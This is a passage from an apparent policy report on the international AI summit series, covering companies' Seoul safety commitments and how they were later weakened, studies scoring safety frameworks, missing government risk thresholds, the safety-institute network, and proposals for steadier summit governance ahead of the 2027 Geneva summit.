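Starmer's summit would probably have had a similar mix of topics. It might well have dropped the word "safety" from its title, since Kyle dropped it from the name of the AI Safety Institute three days after Paris. Investment would have taken up much of the speeches. Bias and inequality would probably have had less time than in Paris, and the government would have been very unlikely to call for binding international rules while it was delaying its own.

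Much of the technical follow-up would probably have continued under a British host. Dennis and colleagues report that the British institute co-hosted a conference in November 2024 where companies gave detailed updates on their safety frameworks. The obvious next step would have been to put those companies on the main stage. Britain had also commissioned Bengio's report, so it would have had reason to give it a proper session. The risk thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul are more doubtful, because governments that agree on a threshold soon have to decide what happens to a company that crosses it.

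The American government might have found a summit on security easier to support. Dennis and colleagues expected the government to care more about national security than about safety or social effects, and they advised the French to make security a core subject. France did not follow this advice, which is another reason to doubt that it was adapting its agenda to Washington. But a security summit hosted by a close American ally might have appealed less to China. France had prepared for China's participation with a joint declaration by Macron and Xi Jinping in May 2024 and a visit by Bouverot to Beijing that November.

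This picture of a British summit may be too hopeful, because in 2026 Starmer's government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither risk nor safety. It was evidently unwilling to insist on those words as a guest. As host, it would have written the first draft and chosen the speakers, so it could have kept safety on the agenda more easily. But Starmer did not even attend the Paris summit, and he might have left safety to his officials and spent his own time with investors.

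### What four summits can prove

With only four summits, nobody can separate the effect of the host from the effect of the year. The lead host changed every time, although Britain co-hosted Seoul and India co-chaired Paris a year before its own summit. Over the same period, AI systems became much more capable, and leaders and their priorities changed. Häge had 40 presidencies of the EU Council to compare and still could not settle how far the chair's own wishes mattered.

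Hosts also volunteer, so they are not a random sample. A government that hopes to promote its AI industry has more reason to host once summits have become places to announce investments. India's selection may therefore have been a result of the new climate as well as a cause of what followed. This is less of a problem for France, because the participants had planned for it to host before the climate changed.

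The summit agenda could change without a change of American president. It widened from Bletchley Park to Seoul, and again in the French plans of mid-2024, all while Biden was president. It changed again between Paris and New Delhi, with Trump in office for both summits.

The reverse, a change of American government while the host stayed the same, has happened only once, during the French preparations. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the five tracks stayed as they were, but the promise to monitor earlier commitments and the role for the safety institutes disappeared. France probably chose the broader agenda for its own reasons, and the events of that winter probably made it easier to drop the remaining safety promises. It is uncertain how much Washington contributed to dropping them, because DeepSeek's success, the rush for investment and the negotiating deadline all came in the same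 few weeks.

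## What became of the catastrophic-risk work begun at the first two summits

French negotiators dropped the promise to monitor companies' safety commitments, but the commitments themselves remained. Three other pieces of work from Bletchley Park and Seoul also remained: the governments' plan to propose risk thresholds, the International AI Safety Report and the network of AI safety institutes. The plan for thresholds has since lapsed, while the report and the network have continued with little help from summit hosts. Legislators in Europe and the United States have turned the companies' commitment to publish a safety framework into a legal duty, but several companies have weakened their promise to stop if a system becomes too dangerous.

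### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies made eight commitments, reproduced in the AI policy database AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each also agreed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would carry out the commitments. Each company would set thresholds at which severe risks became "intolerable", with advice from its home government where appropriate, and describe what it planned to do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", it would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below the threshold.

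The companies wrote that their approaches to all eight commitments "may evolve" because the science was still developing. They promised to tell the public about any change and explain why they made it. A company could therefore loosen even its promise to stop without clearly breaking the agreement, as long as it did so openly.

Nine of the 16 original signers of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, Zhipu AI from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later: Magic and Nvidia from the United States, and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials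 added names to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, noted that several of the new names were Chinese. The commitments were still gaining signers when safety became less prominent at the summits.

### Who met the Paris deadline

Shortly after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, reported that ten of the 16 original signers had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. The test was strict, because it counted companies with incomplete frameworks as falling short, as well as those that had published nothing. Meta and xAI were among the ten, although both had published something.

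By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signers had frameworks, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on devices such as phones. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that none of the three Chinese signers had kept the promise, but that the problem was not specific to China.

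The French company Mistral missed the Paris summit deadline for publishing a safety framework. It still had none in July 2026, and neither did Zhipu, now called Z.ai, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). No later summit set a new deadline for them.

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, before the Bletchley Park summit, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. The other nine companies published theirs after the Seoul summit, so the commitments made there and the Paris deadline were probably the main reason the practice spread beyond the first three.

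### What the frameworks contain

Besides the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute, two research teams have examined the frameworks closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks for SaferAI, a French non-profit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) followed how seven companies changed theirs.

| Study | Subject | Method | Main result | Main weakness |
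|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project, February 2025 | 16 original signers | Letter grades for keeping the Seoul promise | Ten fell short; best grade B- | Counts partial and total failure together |
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 frameworks | 65 weighted criteria, scored from 0 to 100% | Scores from 8% to 34%; median 18% | Judges documents, not conduct |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Nine companies, including two that never signed | Seven experts used evidence on 37 indicators | Best overall grade C+; three companies got an F | Relies partly on companies' own survey answers |
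| Zhu, September 2026 | 12 revisions at seven companies | Traced 710 commitments from one version to the next | 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them | No second human checked the coding independently |

The scores in the SaferAI study look very low partly because Stelling and colleagues compared a young field with industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed serious risks for decades. They called their benchmark aspirational. But they calculated that a company could score 54%, three times the median, by adopting the best existing practice on every criterion.

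The frameworks were weakest on the subjects that had worried the British organisers most in 2023. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Companies mostly described research they hoped to do and did not specify safeguards. Nine of the 12 frameworks scored zero on finding previously unidentified kinds of risk. G42's third-place score of 24% deserves some caution because SaferAI had helped the company write its framework.

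At Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and conditions for halting both release and development. Of the 12 frameworks covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine had such thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's had none of the three.

A company can also publish a good framework and ignore it. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing its tests, although it had promised to share test results. None of the four studies had access to the companies' internal practices, so their scores are better evidence of what companies will promise than of how safely they behave.

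### How companies changed their promises

Zhu's study tests whether companies kept the promise to explain their changes. In revisions that came with some kind of public explanation, companies did not clearly announce 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if vague mentions count as announcements. By the stricter standard, companies failed to announce 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any explanation, which is hard to reconcile with the promise it signed.

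Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating" progress, such as to twice the rate of 2020–2024. It later removed the figures and compared progress only with "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Without a number, outsiders will find it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold.

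The finding that 75% of changes were for the worse leaves out 173 commitments that were entirely new, 57 of them in Meta's 2026 revision. In total, companies added or strengthened about 250 commitments, slightly more than the 230 they weakened, removed or moved elsewhere. The frameworks grew while also becoming looser. But a count gives a new reporting procedure the same weight as a lost promise to stop, though the lost promise matters far more.

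Language models from Anthropic did much of the first coding and the later checks in this study. Their coding matched Zhu's well on the direction of changes but less well on whether a company had announced them, so the figures on unannounced changes are less certain than those on weakening.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The best-known case is Anthropic's. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit closed, Anthropic replaced that commitment with a list of what it would do by itself and recommendations for the whole industry.

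Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it was much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and governments had been slow to act on safety. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards without government help. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to promise restraint alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

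Anthropic had given up a promise it made partly to set an example for competitors. In its place, the company offered public safety goals that it would grade itself on, and risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in certain cases. This gives outsiders more information but a weaker guarantee. Anthropic published long and serious reasons, as the Seoul text requires, but Zhu found that it had not mentioned 27 of the revision's 86 material changes, even in general terms. The company has since published marked-up copies of each of its three smaller revisions, the latest from May 2026.

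### From voluntary promise to law

Many of the largest developers must now have a framework by law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation.

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". These companies can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Those that sign its safety and security chapter must define measurable levels of risk, keep a safety framework, review it at least once a year and send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with an explanation of what changed and why. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, while xAI has signed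 only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give companies 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Few companies had promised such audits in their frameworks.

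Anthropic and GovAI argue that the voluntary frameworks helped shape these laws. This is plausible, since companies' documents showed legislators what they could reasonably ask for, though Anthropic has an interest in crediting a practice it started. The EU passed the AI Act before the Seoul summit, so the commitments cannot explain why Europe decided to regulate, but they may have influenced the later code.

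Unlike under the Seoul promises, a Californian company that ignores its framework now risks a fine, but it still writes its own thresholds and can change them if it publishes a justification. Zhu argues that both the EU and California should require companies to list every material change, because a general explanation can hide many of them. Revisions completed after California's law took effect were no more open than earlier ones, although there were too few to draw a firm conclusion.

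Some companies now keep a separate framework for legal compliance. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match Californian and European rules, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. It moved its promises on security audits from its main framework to that document, without explaining the move in its account of the revision. It also withdrew three earlier versions of the compliance document from the website where it had published them. Readers who want to know what Anthropic has promised have to compare the compliance document with the main framework.

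These laws now require the developers they cover to publish a framework, with or without a summit. For Chinese signers that do little business in Europe or the United States, the Seoul text may still be their only promise to foreign governments to publish one. A later host could ask them about it.

### The missing risk thresholds

Governments had agreed to do part of the work. At the end of the Seoul summit, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said that companies would decide when a model was too dangerous to release, and that countries would work together "to set thresholds where risks become severe".

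Ministers had hoped to have proposals by the Paris summit, but neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains any. Officials may have exchanged ideas in private. Of the four products, only this one clearly lapsed at the summits, and it was the one that most needed governments to act together.

Others have taken over parts of the job. Companies set their own thresholds, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, published guidance on them in 2025. The EU code requires companies that sign its safety chapter to set measurable risk levels. The American government made a decision of this kind on its own in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model called Fable 5 on national security grounds days after its release, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department used export controls, a trade law unrelated to the Seoul process.

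Private thresholds cannot fully replace shared ones, because companies compete. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure danger partly by comparison with other companies' models. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible. This makes some sense, because holding back a model does little good if an equally dangerous one is already available. But if one company lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own rules. A threshold set by governments would have given them all the same fixed standard.

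Governments might have failed even with a more interested host. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. It also cannot show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and newer models appear before such studies finish. If a company with full access to its own model cannot tell whether it has crossed a risk threshold, 27 governments would have struggled to agree on where to set one.

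The catastrophic-risk work begun at the first two summits is still needed. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, each would act only if competitors in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. None of them defined what should trigger a pause, which was close to the question ministers had meant to bring to Paris.

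### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio's report has kept to its schedule better than the rest of the work. The interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the first full edition before Paris in January 2025. Because AI was changing too fast for a yearly publication, the team added two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), appeared in February, shortly before the New Delhi summit.

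In Seoul, governments resolved to support future editions of the International AI Safety Report, but the French organisers then sidelined it, and the New Delhi declaration does not name it.

The experts widened their work anyway. The 2026 edition cites the frameworks that companies such as Naver and G42 wrote after Seoul, the SaferAI assessment, METR's comparison, and a study of whether companies kept earlier promises to the White House. The report therefore does some of the follow-up that the French and Indian hosts did not prioritize, but it has no authority over the companies and depends on what others have already found.

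Britain still provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report through its AI Security Institute. The report depends on that support and on governments nominating experts, but it does not need a summit host's approval. It has met the deadlines set by the summits, but its chance to reach leaders there has depended on the host.

### The network of safety institutes

The network that governments had planned in Seoul began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, between summits. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya joined although it had not signed the Seoul statement of intent. Germany and Italy had signed it but were not members, and neither were India and China.

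According to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes had a broad mission to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to reduce them. A year later, at a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, saw the change as part of a wider trend that already included the British institute.

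Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a response to the pace of AI development and stressed that public trust would help people adopt the technology. Adam Beaumont, the British institute's interim director, said the focus would be on "rigorous, practical ways of testing advanced AI". This is narrower than the job in the mission statement, and it makes the network easier for a government that dislikes talk of safety to support. The United States was still a member in 2026, even though Kratsios had used a visit to New Delhi that February to reject global governance of AI.

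The network has since produced useful technical work, including its first guidance on best practice, which members completed as they met in Seoul in 2026 alongside a large machine-learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British institute, describes the guidance, which advises outside testers on choosing suitable tests, comparing results fairly and getting a model to show its full abilities. The last point matters for catastrophic risk because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless. Members planned to work next on testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves.

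This work still covers severe risks. The Canadian institute, for example, published advice on how much testers should reveal, and suggested withholding sensitive material on chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks. But the network cannot stop a release, and its guidance on measurement leaves companies and national governments to decide what to do about a bad result.

The network's San Diego and Seoul meetings took place alongside research conferences rather than AI summits. This suits a technical group because the people it needs already attend those conferences. If the summits ended, the network could continue almost unchanged, provided that Britain and the other members kept funding their institutes.

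### Where leaders discussed extreme risk in 2026

National leaders returned to the subject of extreme risk in 2026, mostly outside the AI summits, because of what new AI systems could do. In April, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run. The Future of Life Institute reported that leaders in government, finance and technology were alarmed by what such systems had already done.

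In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first full meeting was planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's reviews of evidence overlap with Bengio's report but have the backing of an organisation to which almost every country belongs. Neither body covers military uses of AI. The Dialogue is open to every member state and has a broad agenda, so catastrophic risk has to compete for attention with development and access, much as it did in New Delhi.

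The United States and China discussed AI directly with each other. Axios reported that after their September summit, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without describing them, while the Chinese account said that AI should stay under human control. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, neither country put this in a written statement.

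These talks fit Velasco's view that AI superpowers would not discuss national security in a large meeting. But when only two countries meet, other governments cannot check what they agreed or ask for anything themselves.

On 30 November, Andy Burnham, now the British prime minister, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The first three would have fitted easily into the Bletchley Park programme.

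Britain's choice of the G20 is notable because Britain started the AI summits. As G20 chair, it can put the subject on the agenda, and the group includes the United States, China, India, France and South Korea. It could still raise the same ideas in Geneva in June. The compact is only a proposal so far, and the American and Chinese leaders have published no detailed terms. Leaders gave extreme risk more attention in 2026 than in 2025, but they have not yet agreed on anything as specific as the ministers' statement from Seoul.

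### Work that the summits displaced and work that would have moved anyway

Some of this work was always going to leave the summits. Only legislators can make a company's promise legally binding. Developing testing methods takes engineers who work together all year, which is why governments created a network of institutes. A British host in 2025 would probably have made little difference to where either kind of work ended up.

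The shift in agenda did more damage to work that no one else was responsible for. One such task was to ask companies, in front of heads of government, what they had done since Seoul. Campaigners and researchers now do this in reports, but Mistral and Zhipu have ignored them for almost two years with few consequences. The French president could at least have embarrassed Mistral, a French company. The other task was to agree on thresholds, which was due to happen in Paris but did not happen there. The shift in agenda is an obvious possible cause, although the scientific difficulties and the change of government in Washington might have prevented agreement under any host.

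The summits are harder to blame for the weaker promises to pause. Public questions at a summit might have made the retreat more awkward, but they would not have removed the pressures that Anthropic described. The hosts contributed to the political mood by treating AI mainly as an opportunity, but so did other governments.

Those who wanted to keep the series going whatever its subject expected governments to be grateful for an existing summit when a serious danger appeared. In 2026, Mythos arrived two months after the New Delhi summit, and the next summit was 14 months away. Governments had to act sooner, so they used export controls and took up the summits' original subject in bilateral talks and plans for the G20. The series may still prove its worth in a worse crisis, since Mythos was a warning and not a catastrophe.

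## Whether different rules would keep the agenda steady

The most detailed plan for a steadier series is the memo by Velasco and colleagues, who wanted every summit to keep the governance of advanced AI at its core, whoever the host was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, published it on 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit. It appeared again as a preprint in January 2026. For each of five design elements, the memo compares several options and recommends one or a mixture.

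| Element | Options | Preferred option | Drawback they acknowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding; rotation between regions; joint hosts | Rotation between regions, with countries in each region bidding | Bidding may favour rich countries |
| Secretariat | Host's own staff; small lasting team; independent permanent body | Small lasting team working with the host's staff | It needs continuing funds |
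| Participation | Host's choice; fixed membership; fixed core plus guests; all countries | Two tracks, one for a fixed core and one for a wider group | Core members and guests may clash |
| Agenda | Host alone; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts together; steering committee | Three hosts planning together (a troika), with a multi-year plan and a committee of core members | Large countries may dominate, and hosts lose flexibility |
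| Frequency | Yearly with working groups; roughly every six months; yearly with interim meetings | Yearly with interim meetings | Interim meetings may create a two-tier system |

The secretariat would start small and expand if the summit series grew. Velasco and colleagues warned that giving its job to an existing organisation could damage trust, since China, for example, does not belong to the OECD. At the interim meetings, ministers and technical experts from the core group would check progress on earlier promises and discuss new scientific evidence.

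Most of the plan depends on that core group. Its members would choose each host two years ahead, and only they could bid to host. They would also form the committee that sets the agenda on advanced AI.

### How two tracks would have divided the Paris and New Delhi agendas

Track 1 would cover the governance of advanced AI, and Track 2 its uses in the public interest. Velasco and colleagues suggested choosing Track 1 members by their AI capabilities, experts and regulation, and by the developers under their jurisdiction. They listed 16 likely members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, Spain, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the United States. The leading AI companies would also take part, possibly as observers.

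Under these rules, preparations for the Paris summit would have gone roughly like this:

1. The committee of core members would have set the Track 1 agenda. It would presumably have carried over the unfinished business from Seoul, mainly the companies' safety frameworks and the governments' risk thresholds.
2. South Korea, France and India, as the previous, current and next hosts, would have agreed how Paris fitted into a plan for all three summits.
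3. Core members would have met before the summit to work on the thresholds and ask the companies about their progress.
4. France would have set the Track 2 agenda and invited a wider group of countries. It could have kept public-interest AI, work and culture there, while most of its "trust" track moved to Track 1.
5. At the summit, core members would have negotiated the main declaration, because Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to concentrate their political effort on Track 1. The wider group could still have launched projects such as the Current AI foundation.

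Under the memo's proposal, Macron could have made the same investment announcements, but the rules were meant to stop his officials from deciding alone whether companies presented their frameworks. Velasco and colleagues also wrote that hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". The memo has no rule for settling a dispute if, for example, the committee asked for risk thresholds and France did not want them. The Trump administration, then three weeks in office, would also have had a seat on the committee, and could have refused a Track 1 text on safety as easily as it refused the Paris statement.

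In New Delhi, six of India's seven working groups would have fitted into Track 2 with little change. The seventh, on safe and trusted AI, would probably have split. India could have kept the shared collection of testing tools in Track 2, while core members decided what to discuss about frontier systems. Brazil, which co-chaired that group, is not on the list of 16, and neither are seven of the other ten foreign co-chairs.

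India would have had a say in both tracks. But the main declaration would have had at most 16 endorsers, and India clearly wanted a long list of them.

### Objections to the plan

Velasco and colleagues concede that standard procedures risk "diluting the high-profile political engagement" that comes with a host's freedom. To address this, they would give the host Track 2. That may not satisfy a leader whose government pays for the whole event while a committee of other governments sets the agenda for the main declaration.

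The core group would also exclude most of the world. It leaves out 13 of the 28 participants Britain invited to Bletchley Park, including all five from Africa and Latin America. Velasco and colleagues reply that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI issues, and that governments would review the membership criteria from time to time. This answer is reasonable for subjects such as access to computing power, but weaker for catastrophic risk, which also threatens countries that would have no vote on how to prevent it.

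The narrow membership also conflicts with other parts of the plan. Africa and Latin America could never take a turn in a regional rotation, because neither has a core member to bid. Switzerland is not a core member either, so could not have hosted the Geneva summit, even though Velasco and colleagues favour neutral venues as a way to attract the major AI powers.

The core may be too large for some purposes. Transformer wrote before the New Delhi summit that only the United States and China could develop frontier models. Some of the other 14 members have useful powers, such as the EU's binding rules and Britain's testing institute, but the United States and China have the most sensitive information and might still prefer to talk alone.

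The hardest problem is that nobody can impose the rules. A later host that ignored the multi-year plan would face little more than complaints. The climate conferences grew out of a treaty, but Velasco and colleagues describe the AI summits as taking a "reverse" path, in which a formal structure would have to grow out of existing meetings. Governments would need to give up some freedom voluntarily. The current and next hosts are best placed to start this, but they would be giving up control of the agenda just as they acquired it.

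### A lighter proposal from GovAI

In January 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, published a shorter set of proposals by Dennis and colleagues. They wanted governments in Paris to agree on a clear scope for the series, and thought the trust and safety of advanced AI was the natural choice. They also asked for a more open way of choosing hosts and a regular timetable. Under their plan, governments would name hosts two summits ahead, as they did at Bletchley Park when they chose Seoul and Paris. Four of the five authors also helped to write the Oxford memo, so the overlap between the two plans is not independent support for either.

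The proposal's most distinctive idea was to give each summit two hosts, a leading AI country and another country. Unlike the Oxford plan, this would give countries that don't lead in AI a real share of power. Joint hosting has had mixed results. Britain and South Korea kept safety prominent in Seoul, but France and India, in a similar partnership in Paris nine months later, did not. France has a leading AI developer in Mistral, so the Paris pairing arguably met the proposal's condition. Joint hosting seems to protect a subject only if at least one host cares about it.

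Dennis and colleagues also wanted each summit to track companies' progress on their safety promises. They thought preserving existing promises might matter more than securing stronger ones, because demanding too much during the change of government in Washington could drive participants away. Tracking progress is the most modest of the proposals and would have needed only time in the programme and a willing host.

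### The record of the G7, the G20 and the climate conferences

The G7, the G20 and the UN climate conferences all change hosts regularly, but under very different rules. The G7's rules are the loosest. It has no permanent secretariat, and each presidency sets the agenda, according to the document archive G7G20 Documents.

The G7 moved away from its original subject even though its hosts rotate in a fixed order. Macroeconomic policy took up 52% of the leaders' communiqué in 1975 but 0.2% in 2006, according to *G7 France* (2026), a collection of articles for that year's summit in Évian. That share rose to 9% after the financial crisis and 30% in the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, then fell to 4% by 2024. This gives some support to people who want to keep the AI summits going whatever their subject, since G7 leaders returned to economic policy when they needed to.

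The G7's agenda also grew, but without binding rules, a host can shrink an agenda as well as expand it. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 14 commitments at the first summit and 698 in 2023. The number fell to 469 in 2024, and Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, counted only 150 at Canada's summit in 2025.

#### A troika and two tracks in the G20

The G20 formally adopted a troika in 2011, which makes it a useful test of the Oxford plan. Its agenda kept growing, with new working groups on tourism in 2020, culture in 2021, and research and innovation in 2024. By 2025 it had 21 working groups. Twenty of the 21 members answered a survey for the South African G20 Presidency's *G20@20 Review* (2025). Only 45% agreed that the rotating presidency and troika had been effective in following up past commitments, and 40% were neutral. Three quarters thought the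 G20 had become less effective over time, and their reasons included an overly broad agenda and too little continuity from year to year.

The survey measured governments' opinions, so it cannot show how much faster the agenda would have grown without a troika. Some members proposed strengthening the troika by giving all three hosts shared goals, but many objected that this could interfere with each presidency's right to set its own agenda.

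The G20 offers better evidence for having two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors, who started the group in 1999, still have a Finance Track. Leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, run a separate Sherpa Track, which has taken in most of the newer subjects. 15% of members were unhappy with the number of working groups in the Finance Track, which has six, compared with 80% for the Sherpa Track, which has 15. Members also rated the G20's work on finance and tax much more highly than its work on tourism and culture.

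The G20's two tracks are close to what Velasco and colleagues hope for, which is a stable core beside a second track that expands and changes. But more than a third of members thought the two tracks coordinated poorly. Every G20 member belongs to both, so the example doesn't show whether other countries would accept exclusion from the more important track.

A host can easily set these arrangements aside, as the United States did in 2026. It built its G20 presidency around four working groups and broke up the troika by excluding South Africa, the previous host. The Lowy Institute's *The G20 under Trump* found that ministers reached agreements on energy and emerging technologies but not on forced labour or excess industrial capacity. It concluded that fewer priorities do not necessarily produce more consensus.

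The American government also did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the UN to the G20 leaders' summit, according to *IMF, World Bank, UN and others not invited to G20 summit* (Fitzgerald and Massoud, 2026). A year earlier, members had broadly agreed that all three organisations should remain part of the G20 process.

#### Standing mandates in the climate talks

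The climate conferences have a treaty, a secretariat and rules for setting agendas. The secretariat drafts each agenda with the conference president, and all the countries must agree to any new item. In 2011, for example, India failed to get intellectual property added.

The number of items on these agendas still rose between 1995 and 2023, by 50% for the governing bodies and by 87% for the bodies that prepare their decisions, according to *Options for reducing overlapping items on the provisional agendas* (2024), a paper by the UNFCCC secretariat. Standing mandates were part of the cause, because each new agreement brought its own items and any item negotiators did not finish at one session came back at the next.

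The climate presidencies have also had a troika, but only since the end of 2023, so these figures cannot show whether it helps. In a later note, the UNFCCC (2025) still described the growing number of agenda items as a challenge. Governments and observers were proposing multi-year planning and better follow-up of the initiatives that presidencies launch, much as Velasco and colleagues had for AI.

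However, an agenda can grow without losing its original subject. *What's on the Agenda?* (Allan and Bhandary, 2024) catalogues 218 climate agendas from 1995 to 2019. Apart from procedure, the two most common subjects over the whole period were cutting emissions and reporting on climate action. Macroeconomic policy had no standing mandate to protect it in the G7. The comparison is rough, because one study counted agenda items and the other measured shares of a text, but it suggests a standing mandate can stop a new host from dropping a subject.

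A rule that keeps a subject on the agenda cannot make governments act on it. Emissions from aviation and shipping appeared on climate agendas 38 times, yet governments had held no substantive discussion of them since 2005. The number of agenda items on cutting emissions also fell from 40 in 2012 to 18 in 2019, partly because the Paris Agreement left each country to set its own targets.

Hosts can still add topics and events outside the formal agenda. Boston University's *Seizing the COPportunity* describes how oceans were taken up without the usual wait because Chile, which held the presidency in 2019, promoted the subject. Britain added a leaders' summit to the Glasgow conference in 2021, although there was no treaty to conclude. Later hosts also added leaders' summits, and ecbi (2026), a group that studies climate negotiations, found that this increased attendance further.

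A standing mandate for frontier AI would therefore probably have kept risk thresholds on the programme in Paris and New Delhi. But it would not have stopped the rest of the programme from growing, and governments could still have put off agreeing on the thresholds every year.

### Which rules governments have adopted

Governments have adopted very little of the Oxford plan. Its timetable called for naming the next three hosts within six months and settling participation rules, joint planning and handover procedures within a year. The choice of the third host, the United Arab Emirates, became public only in February 2026, a year after the memo. No group of countries voted on it. Hosts have so far alternated between Europe and Asia, though no rule requires this.

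The troika has come closest to adoption, since India and the Emirates both have some part in the Geneva summit. The arrangement is informal, though, and there is no sign of a shared multi-year agenda.

The series still has no secretariat or core membership. The two-track model was only a proposal when Transformer described it in February 2026, and the New Delhi summit did not use it. The yearly schedule has also slipped. The gaps between summits have grown from six months to nine and then twelve, and the Geneva summit will come 16 months after New Delhi. Ministers hold no interim meetings. The network of safety institutes does some of the technical work, but it does not include China or India, which Velasco and colleagues would both put in the core group.

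## The contest over the agenda of the 2027 Geneva summit

The Swiss government will hold the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, Geneva's exhibition centre. The summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all" and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Almost everything that earlier hosts discussed would fit under one of these. Members of the Swiss parliament are publicly urging the government to put severe global risks at the centre of the summit while the programme can still be changed.

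In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a press release from August 2026, the Swiss Federal Council put the cost of the main event at about 6 million Swiss francs. It also appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate. Gianotti ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. She coordinates the preparations across ministries and can suggest initiatives for governments to launch at the summit.

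### Swiss interests behind the plan

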